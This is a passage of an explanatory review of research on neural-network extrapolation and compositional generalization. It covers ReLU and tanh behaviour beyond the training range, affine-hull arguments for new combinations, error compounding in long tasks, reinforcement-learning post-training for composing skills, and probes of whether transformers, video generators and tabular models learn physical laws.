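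The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss, in an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime. In this setting, the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Real networks of various depths and widths behaved similarly. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99.

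This default is an advantage if the true law is linear, but the theorem requires the training data to surround the origin, with examples in every direction from it. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. Masses and concentrations are never negative, so raw measurements of them don't meet the theorem's requirement. Subtracting each input's average can often fix this, but it can't make up for an input that never varied.

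The same result suggests that a feature map will suit a ReLU network if it leaves the network only a linear function to learn. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. When the inputs were masses, positions and velocities, the networks did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then added an input for each pair of bodies: the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of their distance. This term is a function of the original inputs, so it adds no information, but the change in velocity is a weighted sum of such terms. Predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

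### Plateaus

Older networks often use tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large positive or negative inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network with one input and such units approaches a constant exponentially fast. To the right of a training interval that ends at b, the distance between the prediction f(x) and its final value f∞ satisfies

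|f(x) − f∞| ≤ C · e^(−κ(x − b))

for some positive numbers C and κ. They summarise this as convergence to a constant at the border of the training data, which is stronger than what the formula guarantees. C and κ depend on the network's weights, and a unit such as tanh(0.01x) is still almost straight at x = 20. So the plateau is certain to come, but it may begin well past the edge.

In practice, the flattening can begin early. In the experiment on x² between 1 and 2, a model that continued in a straight line with slope 4 would have an average error of about 52% between 2 and 10, and one that stayed at 4 would have an error of about 90%. Aguilar and colleagues' network, which used tanh units, had an error of 85.1%, close to the figure for a flat line. This may also explain why taking logarithms didn't help. Logarithms turned the function into a straight line, but the network's error was still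 83.3%.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also tried changing how a network extrapolates by default. They added the outputs of several small networks of different depths and compared this combined network with a standard one on four functions. Outside the training range, the combined network reduced the squared error from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic. It increased the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh, the only one of the four functions whose plateau matched the standard network's.

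### Drifting towards the average

Straight lines and plateaus describe what happens as an input moves ever farther in one direction, but the pixel values of unfamiliar photographs stay within the usual limits. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied such inputs in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, using eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards a single constant.

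This constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a model trained to minimise squared error, that guess is the average of the training answers, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how signals pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weight matrices than signals from familiar ones, and they shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In trained networks, the output produced by the biases alone was close to the best constant guess.

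A drift towards the average can make a system more cautious, even though the average is not a correct answer. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and declining to answer scored 0. One model learned to predict the score of each option. A guess made without any information about the image is right one time in ten, so its expected score is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, compared with 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, this model's predictions approached those values and it declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because its training did not reward declining.

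The drift does not always happen. When researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimates age moved away from the average and predicted higher ages. They suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. A digit classifier's predictions also moved away from the constant on images deliberately altered to fool it. In both cases, the internal signals grew instead of shrinking.

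### Whether simplicity or pretraining can choose correctly

One could object that the sine and the polynomial are not equally plausible. Scientists routinely prefer simpler laws, and a large model may have been pretrained on enough patterns to identify the right one.

Extrapolation works when the way a model extends its fit beyond the data happens to match the truth. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units extrapolate a tanh function well if the training range is wide enough, and that two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolate quadratic functions. Weaker assumptions can also help over short distances. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) cites a method by Shen and Meinshausen that constrains a function just past the edge of the data, provided the function only rises or only falls.

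Simplicity is harder to apply as a general rule because it depends on how one measures it. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed unless one restricts the possible functions, and propose preferring those that satisfy simpler differential equations. The sine satisfies y″ = −y, while the ninth-degree polynomial's tenth derivative is zero. The sine's equation involves fewer derivatives, but the polynomial's has fewer terms. Counting derivatives would favour the sine here. It would also favour 4^(x−1), which satisfies y′ = 1.386y, over x², whose third derivative is zero, so anyone using this rule on data from x² would choose the wrong law.

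TimesFM continued the sine well because it tends to predict waves. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the polynomial, it continued those as a wave too, with an error of 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% measured against the polynomial that had produced the data. This tendency is sensible for a forecasting model, since many time series repeat every day or every year, but it means that the model's success on the sine is not evidence that it had identified the process.

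The format of the data can override such a preference. When TimesFM was given points from x² with the outputs converted to logarithms, it continued them roughly as the exponential 4^(x−1). Its error was 20.6% against the exponential and more than 9,999% against x².

Pretraining can also help by making unfamiliar inputs familiar. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models such as BERT give similar internal descriptions to inputs with similar meanings, so some new inputs fall inside the training region. This would explain some of the success of foundation models on data that look new. It works only if pretraining covered the relevant variation. A model that can represent the right pattern may also still not learn it. Aguilar and colleagues trained sequence models on labels that repeated with a fixed period. Models given the exact period made almost no errors on later positions.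 When a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, had to learn a single frequency itself, it got between 66% and 90% of the later labels wrong on average, depending on the period.

A model can be accurate inside the window without having the right preference, and a model with the wrong preference can even be more accurate there. In a test with two periodic inputs, a feature map whose frequency was 10% too low had an average error of 0.004 inside the window, compared with 0.008 for the correct map. Outside the window, its error rose to 0.258, while the correct map's stayed at 0.008.

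The same problem arises with real measurements. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance a and the star's mass M, and becomes a straight-line relationship when all three are logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues used 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 4.2% on the inner planets and 3.8% on the outer ones. TabPFN received the same two quantities in four formats:

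| Inputs to TabPFN | Error on inner planets | Error on outer planets |
|---|---|---|
| a and M | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| log a and M | 4.4% | 20.8% |
| a and log M | 4.4% | 7,188.4% |
| log a and log M | 4.3% | 27.6% |

The formats have practically identical errors on the inner planets, so nobody could tell from those errors that one format is hundreds of times worse than another on the outer planets. Knowing Kepler's law would have helped an astronomer avoid the worst format, but it would not have been enough to identify the best one for TabPFN.

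## New combinations of familiar parts

A model may have seen many blue objects and many squares in training, but never a blue square. Handling such cases correctly is called compositional generalization. In the failures on sines and planets, by contrast, x itself was outside its training range.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a new combination, and that the term can cover new arrangements of objects or new sequences of functions and tasks, as well as new pairings of colours and shapes. Robots, for example, can struggle with new combinations of skills they have already learned, according to *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026).

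Combinations can be new to different degrees. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), which trains models on puzzles governed by several rules, distinguishes a new set of rules from a pair that never occurred together. A set of three rules can be new even if each pair of them has occurred before.

In experiments so far, a model's success with new combinations depends mainly on how varied its training combinations are, whether it represents the parts separately, and whether its training rewards combining them.

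### The blue square

Programmers often encode categories as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for each value that applies and a 0 for each value that doesn't. With the order red, blue, square, circle, a small dataset might look like this:

| Object | Vector | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Yes |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Yes |
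| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | No |

The blue square is outside the convex hull of the other three. Its first number is 0, so a weighted average could include neither of the red objects, which leaves only the blue circle. But it is inside the affine hull, which allows negative weights:

blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle

Suppose a model predicts an object's price by adding one amount for its colour and another for its shape. If the training prices are 5 for a red square, 9 for a blue circle and 6 for a red circle, every such model that fits them predicts 5 + 9 − 6 = 8 for a blue square. This prediction is correct if the true prices are additive too.

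If collectors pay an extra 20 for blue squares, the true price is 28, but nothing in the training data shows this. Adding a term that equals c for blue squares and zero for everything else doesn't change the fit to the three known prices, whatever c is, just as adding c(100 − x² − y²) didn't change the fit to the data on the ring. A network that can represent such interactions could therefore predict any price for the blue square.

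In *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues apply the same sum to photographs in the Waterbirds dataset, which shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. They assume that each attribute contributes its own term to the logarithm of an image's probability, apart from a normalising constant. Under this assumption, they prove that a suitably built classifier can handle a missing combination if that combination lies in the affine hull of the training combinations, but that it can't be guaranteed to work outside that hull.

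To test the classifier, they removed one combination at a time from the training data and measured accuracy on whichever combination the model handled worst:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 58.7% |
| NICO++ (objects in various settings) | 35.3% | 40.3% |

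The ordinary classifier's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 68.4%, even though it failed almost completely on one combination. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of additivity, because the additive classifier also learned from labels for the second attribute, such as the background. Another method that used those labels reached 75.5% on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the best of the other methods reached only 67.8%.

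### How many combinations are enough

Even an additive model, which predicts an object's price by adding a price for its color and a price for its shape, needs training combinations that are linked by shared colors or shapes. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with triangles and stars. The training data then don't determine the price of a green square. Raising the prices of red and blue by 1 and lowering the prices of squares and circles by 1 would leave every training price unchanged but lower the predicted price of a green square. Adding a single green circle to the training data would remove this ambiguity.

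If the training combinations are a random sample, surprisingly few are enough. For m attributes with d possible values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the affine hull of

2c(md + d log d)

random combinations contains all dᵐ possible combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. With five attributes of ten values each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the formula asks for about 1,460 of them to reach a probability of 90%.

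Ordinary networks need much more variety. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image-recognition networks to name two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour. In one test, each attribute had three values and the training data covered six of the nine combinations. These six overlap enough for an additive model to work out the other three. The networks were almost perfect on the familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on the new ones, even though the researchers favoured the networks by picking the version of each that scored best on the test itself.

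Uselis and colleagues then gave the networks up to four times as many images, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60–80%. This is less surprising given that each value occurred in only one combination. If every 3 was red, for example, a network could name the colour by recognising the digit, and more images of red 3s could not correct the mistake. The experiment shows that adding images of the same combinations doesn't help, but larger real datasets usually add new combinations as well.

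Training on more combinations did help. With less than 10% of the possible combinations in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. With 25–75% it reached 60–80%, and with more than 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. As the share of combinations grew, the networks' internal features came closer to a factored representation, in which the vector for a red 3 is the vector for red plus the vector for 3. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features were exactly such a sum, and the vectors were sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per value would be enough for perfect accuracy on all the others.

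Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. The researchers used two combinations per value to estimate the separate vectors inside CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision models. On some attributes of each dataset, at least one of the models exceeded 90% accuracy, but they did worse on other attributes. Pretraining data are also less varied than you would expect from their size. Most pairings of common nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple", rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

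Variety in training data also matters for other kinds of model. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of training images, image generators benefit more from additional combinations than from additional examples of the same ones. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 4,000 synthetic examples chosen to cover varied but sensible combinations of skills. Its score on WildBench, a benchmark of complex requests, rose from 34.2 to 36.3. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples that combined skills at random instead lowered the score from 34.2 to 30.8, so variety alone was not enough.

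### Old tests and what became of them

The original dispute was about language. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out, for example, that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, which tests whether neural networks have this ability by having them translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did well on randomly selected commands they hadn't seen, but they almost always failed on "jump twice" if they had learned "jump" only on its own.

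*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar failure. Networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence during training often made errors when it was the object. The paper suggests that a network may build factored representations only for the combinations in its training data.

Language models have since solved SCAN. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had a model break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order, and it got at least 99% right.

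Multiplication had a similar history. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that accuracy fell as calculations required more steps. A year later, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed them. This showed that a transformer can learn multiplication, but because the model was trained on multiplication itself, the result didn't show that a model can combine skills it learned separately.

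### How errors multiply

Long calculations are difficult even for a model that is good at each step. If a model gets each step right with probability p whenever the earlier steps are right, and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that chance is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

This rule no longer holds when each step is checked. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the model redoes each rejected step with an independent 99% chance of success. Only about 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Programs that split long tasks among several agents can include such checks.

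A perfect check of the final answer can also be enough. Ten independent attempts at the 100-step task have a 99% chance of including a correct one. This doesn't work for 1,000 steps, because almost every attempt fails. The step-by-step checker still gives a 36% chance of success at that length. Neither method helps much if the model makes the same mistake whenever it retries.

The rule pⁿ also assumes that a step is as easy inside a long task as on its own. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, derive a limit that doesn't need this assumption:

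chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the isolated steps it trained on. Each situation that can arise in the long task has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise in an error-free run divided by its probability in the isolated training steps. C is the largest of these ratios. If every situation is as common in the long task as in training, C is the number of steps, so an error rate of 1% over 20 steps means at most a 20% chance of failure. But if one situation makes up a tenth of the long task and only a thousandth of the training steps, C is at least 2,000, and the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If a situation never occurs in the isolated steps, a model could score perfectly on those steps and still fail the long task.

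Accuracy on long tasks can be lower than the product of the accuracies on each step. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find routes through a single room. Each model then trained itself on larger grids, using labels made by joining its own routes for smaller ones. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on one room averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, and one that started with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. Multiplying the starting accuracy once per room would give averages of roughly 96% and 25%.

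Correct parts can also produce a wrong whole if the rule for joining them is wrong. Shin and colleagues had models add long numbers by splitting them into blocks and writing the blocks' sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. Training on labels produced this way eventually made the models worse. When the researchers filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, the models improved again and even solved new sums that had these carries.

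Filtering didn't help in another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The joining rule could never produce a run longer than the longest one in either half. Overall accuracy was high, but it was close to zero when the string's longest run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

### When a new combination is not really new

A benchmark can make composition look easier than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings, keeping a fifth of the sequences for testing. Models trained only on final answers often did well on unseen sequences of ordinary functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. When the functions were random lookup tables that replace each letter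 with another, the same kind of model scored exactly 0%, even on sequences of two functions.

The reason is that different sequences of ordinary functions often do the same thing. Taking the vowels and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting first and then taking the vowels. A model can therefore answer correctly on an unseen sequence by applying a function it has already learned. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed this by adding a "nothing" function, which returns its input unchanged, to the lookup tables. "A, nothing, B" now had the same effect as "A, B, nothing", and accuracy on unseen sequences rose from zero to nearly 100%.

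They then split the sequences of ordinary functions into training and test sets so that no test sequence gave the same answer as any training sequence on even 1% of inputs. Accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data. They conclude that a combination should count as new only if it produces a new overall function.

Models that had also trained on the intermediate results did far better. They were almost perfect on unseen sequences of the same length, including sequences of lookup tables. But they too became less accurate when functions appeared in positions where those functions had been rare in training.

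### Skills that work alone but not together

Skills learned separately can fail when combined, even when each is almost perfect alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports experiments with soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers that steer a language model without changing its weights. Each block was trained for one operation. For example, one shifted the digits of 26647378 left to give 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

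When a single call to the model handled both blocks, average accuracy was at most 7.6% for each of the seven models tested. When a second call applied the second block to the written output of the first, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Errors in the individual skills can't explain this gap, since two independent steps that are each 90% accurate would still both succeed 81% of the time.

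The researchers also trained new blocks alongside other learned blocks. These pairs reached a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. But when the researchers replaced the partner with another block that performed the same operation, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. The blocks had apparently adapted to each other's particular numbers instead of learning a general way to work in combination. This problem might be specific to soft prompts, because skills that a model learns in its own weights don't have to share a prompt.

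### Training on combinations

Reinforcement learning has a model try problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this method can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught 25 string functions to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using meaningless names such as func_16 so that the names wouldn't reveal what the functions did. Then they used reinforcement learning on some of the functions, either one at a time or in pairs, and tested the model on combinations of the others.

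Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of three stayed near zero. Training on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs, without reinforcement learning, improved accuracy on combinations of three by less than one percentage point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also finds that performance stops improving early with this kind of fine-tuning, while models trained with reinforcement learning solve problems that the original model rarely solves even with many more attempts.

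On combinations of five functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. This is evidence against the common objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If that were so, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Practice on pairs also changed the kinds of error the model made. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to combinations of three ignored the combination altogether, and afterwards none did.

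Still, 30% is well below the 73% expected for three functions in a row if each worked 90% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from functions that lengthen the string and so make the next step harder.

He and colleagues found the same difference between practising steps and practising whole tasks. They trained models to maintain data structures, such as lists and search trees, by inserting and deleting items. Reinforcement learning on single operations improved performance on those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Models trained on single operations performed them nearly perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as problems grew.

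Reinforcement learning may need some examples of combination to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it greatly improved a model's accuracy on chains of three to five problems if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those chains, accuracy did not improve, although the model could solve the individual problems. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because their model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve from the start, while a model that never solves a longer chain produces no correct solutions to reinforce.

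Success also depends on the kind of combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations that were new to them, but they remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately had only limited success on problems that required both, mostly when the skills were closely related.

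The language models that Yuan, He and their colleagues tested were small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may do better. Florian Redhardt and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that increasing data and model size led to success on unseen combinations, as long as the training data covered enough combinations.

Learning to combine skills in one subject can help a model in another, but only if the model already has the skills it needs there. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without any reinforcement learning on it. A model that knew the basic arithmetic for the puzzle solved 17% of the three-number problems, and 35% after practice on combinations of string functions. A model with the same practice but without the basic arithmetic for Countdown failed completely. A study by He and colleagues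 likewise found only modest gains on tasks that required skills absent from training, such as working with data in several dimensions.

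## Predicting well without learning the underlying law

A model can fit every case that has been measured without learning the underlying law, which also holds for cases nobody has measured yet. For example, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws both predict where a planet will be next year, but only Newton's laws also predict the path of a spacecraft that passes close to Jupiter. A network that had learned Newton's laws from planetary orbits could therefore extrapolate to the spacecraft, while one that had only learned to continue ellipses could not. Comparing their errors on ordinary orbits wouldn't show which network had learned the laws.

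Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a version of this for data generated by hidden variables that are each +1 or −1. The training data cover only cases where few of the variables are −1. For some tasks, a model that recovers the hidden variables and a model that uses the simplest direct formula both make no errors on these cases. Over all possible cases, the first model still makes no errors, but the second has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0 when the correct answers are +1 or −1.

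Researchers test whether a model has learned the underlying law by examining its internal signals, its predictions for unfamiliar cases, and how it learns new tasks. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model learns new tasks. If the model has learned the underlying law, its inductive bias should favour functions of the system's state, which is the set of quantities that determine what happens next, such as the masses, positions and velocities of a planet and its star. The model should therefore treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

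Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2. The probe works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the next move in many such sequences.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 sequences labelled by where they end.
3. Have the fine-tuned model label new sequences.
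4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

Two sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and the "respecting state" score measures how often they do. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels, which the "distinguishing state" score measures. A model that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect score on the first measure and fail the second. Both scores run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

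The researchers also ran the probe on the board game Othello. Here the state is the arrangement of discs, and the model's only input is the list of moves. The table shows results for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Model | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
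| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After pretraining, both networks' top predictions for the next Othello move were legal more than 99% of the time, but pretraining made both networks worse at distinguishing boards. One reason is that different boards can allow the same moves, so a model that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell those boards apart. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones.

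### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

They then ran the probe with simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities as the new tasks. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

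F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To find out what rule the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

As a control, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that averages the forces in the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the data and the search were good enough to find it.

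All the samples came from one fine-tuned network and differed only in which 1,000 predictions the researchers drew, so the five formulas don't show that the network contained five laws. More likely, the predictions didn't follow any short formula, and the search fit chance patterns that differed from sample to sample.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn it. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances accurately enough to compute a force that depends on them. The best linear fit from the network's token vectors to a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and a circular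 orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

Liu and colleagues made three changes, each of which adds an inductive bias without stating the law of gravity:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points had similar inputs.
- They added noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
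- They varied how many past positions the network could see, down to only two.

Two positions are enough in their simulation. If r₀ and r₁ are successive positions, measured from the sun and separated by a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − (Δt)² · GM · r₁ / |r₁|³

The difference between r₁ and r₀ gives the velocity, and the last term is the effect of gravity from a sun of mass M.

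They then checked how well a straight-line readout of the network's internal signals could recover the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done, while the network given two computed something very close to Newton's force. The network with the longer history also predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing between them by test error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

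This is good evidence that a standard transformer can learn to compute forces from orbits, but it doesn't completely answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas the suns in the original study had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of ours. When the mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the next one, so the network would need at least a third. A straight-line readout also shows only that a quantity is present in the network, and researchers have to know which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network will cope better with truly unfamiliar cases.

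### Videos of moving objects

A video generator never receives masses or velocities as numbers, so it has to infer them from images. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models from scratch on simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. (This is a different team from the Kang and colleagues who studied unfamiliar photographs.) For rolling balls with speeds and sizes within the training range, their model's velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring the true videos. Outside that range, it was 0.427. Neither larger models nor up to a hundred times as much data reliably reduced this error.

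The models seemed to imitate the nearest training example. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Another model, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason.

Models did better on new combinations of objects. In another experiment, each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding. Human viewers judged 67% of the generated videos of new combinations physically abnormal when training covered 6 of the 70 possible combinations, but 10% when it covered 60.

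The convex hull of the training data predicted some of the failures. In collisions, errors were small for pairs of speeds in a gap surrounded by training data and large outside the hull. But a model trained only on very slow and very fast rolling balls pushed medium speeds towards one extreme or the other, although those speeds were inside the hull. Narrowing the gap between the slow and fast training speeds improved its predictions.

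In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much better results with models already trained on large video collections. They adapted six of these models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training rewarded accurate video and did not penalize breaking physical laws.

Their hardest test relied on the fact that a wide pendulum swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one. The period is about 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. To rule out copying, the researchers replaced those two seconds with a fake swing whose period didn't depend on its width, and the models still produced most of the effect.

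Two networks trained from scratch on the same lamp videos had about half the validation error of Wan, the best of the six adapted models, but they extrapolated worse. For lamps shorter or longer than any in training, Li and colleagues calculated the pendulum length implied by each generated swing. Wan's implied length was beyond the training range, in the right direction, in all 36 cases, compared with only 14 to 18 for the networks trained from scratch. When shown three lamps instead of one, these networks merged them into a single lamp in the middle.

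These results are the best evidence here that a model can follow a law beyond the examples used to adapt it. They don't show that a model can discover a law from nothing, because the original training videos probably included many swinging objects. Brief events also remained difficult to predict. When a rocking block hit the floor, the predicted block lost at most 31% of the speed it should have lost.

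A model can also follow a law in one situation and appear to lack it in another. The model Hunyuan left a lamp hanging in mid-air when given a single image of it held at 60°, but continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of motion ending in the same position. Li and colleagues conclude that a wrong video may come from a wrong estimate of the state. On the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026), video models also do worse when the outcome of one law, such as the speed of a falling object, is the starting point for another.

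Real accidents are even harder to predict. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave four video generators footage that stopped just as an accident became unavoidable, such as when a running child began to stumble. Human reviewers judged that only 6.8% to 14.0% of the continuations showed the actual accident. The generated videos tended to return to routine activity instead.

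A written warning raised the figure to 62.2% for one model, and to between 9.3% and 19.4% for the other three. A language model wrote the warnings after seeing only the footage from before the accident. But each warning included the likely consequence, so the improvement shows that a generator can depict an accident it has been told about, which is easier than predicting one. The study also uses "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from routine, but accident videos are common online, and the generators may well have trained on some.

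### Tables of physical measurements

In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four tabular models on data generated from 316 physics equations. TabPFN-3, the newest version of TabPFN, ranked best overall, ahead of six conventional methods, even after the researchers tuned those methods to each problem. The researchers found no sign that the models had seen the equations in pretraining.

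The models were much worse at extrapolating. The researchers gave them 200 exact measurements of an oscillation that dies away and had them predict the rest. All four models' predictions flattened out within about half a cycle. TabPFN-3 still ranked first on test points outside the training range, but that only means the other methods did worse.

They also checked whether the models benefit from physical units, which can greatly simplify a problem. Suppose a table lists the length of a pendulum, its mass, the strength of gravity and the period of small swings. The only combination of the inputs with units of time is √(length/gravity), so the period must be a constant multiplied by that, and one measurement is enough to find the constant. In general, n inputs whose units involve k independent dimensions form only n − k independent unitless combinations, and the problem gets simpler as that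 number falls.

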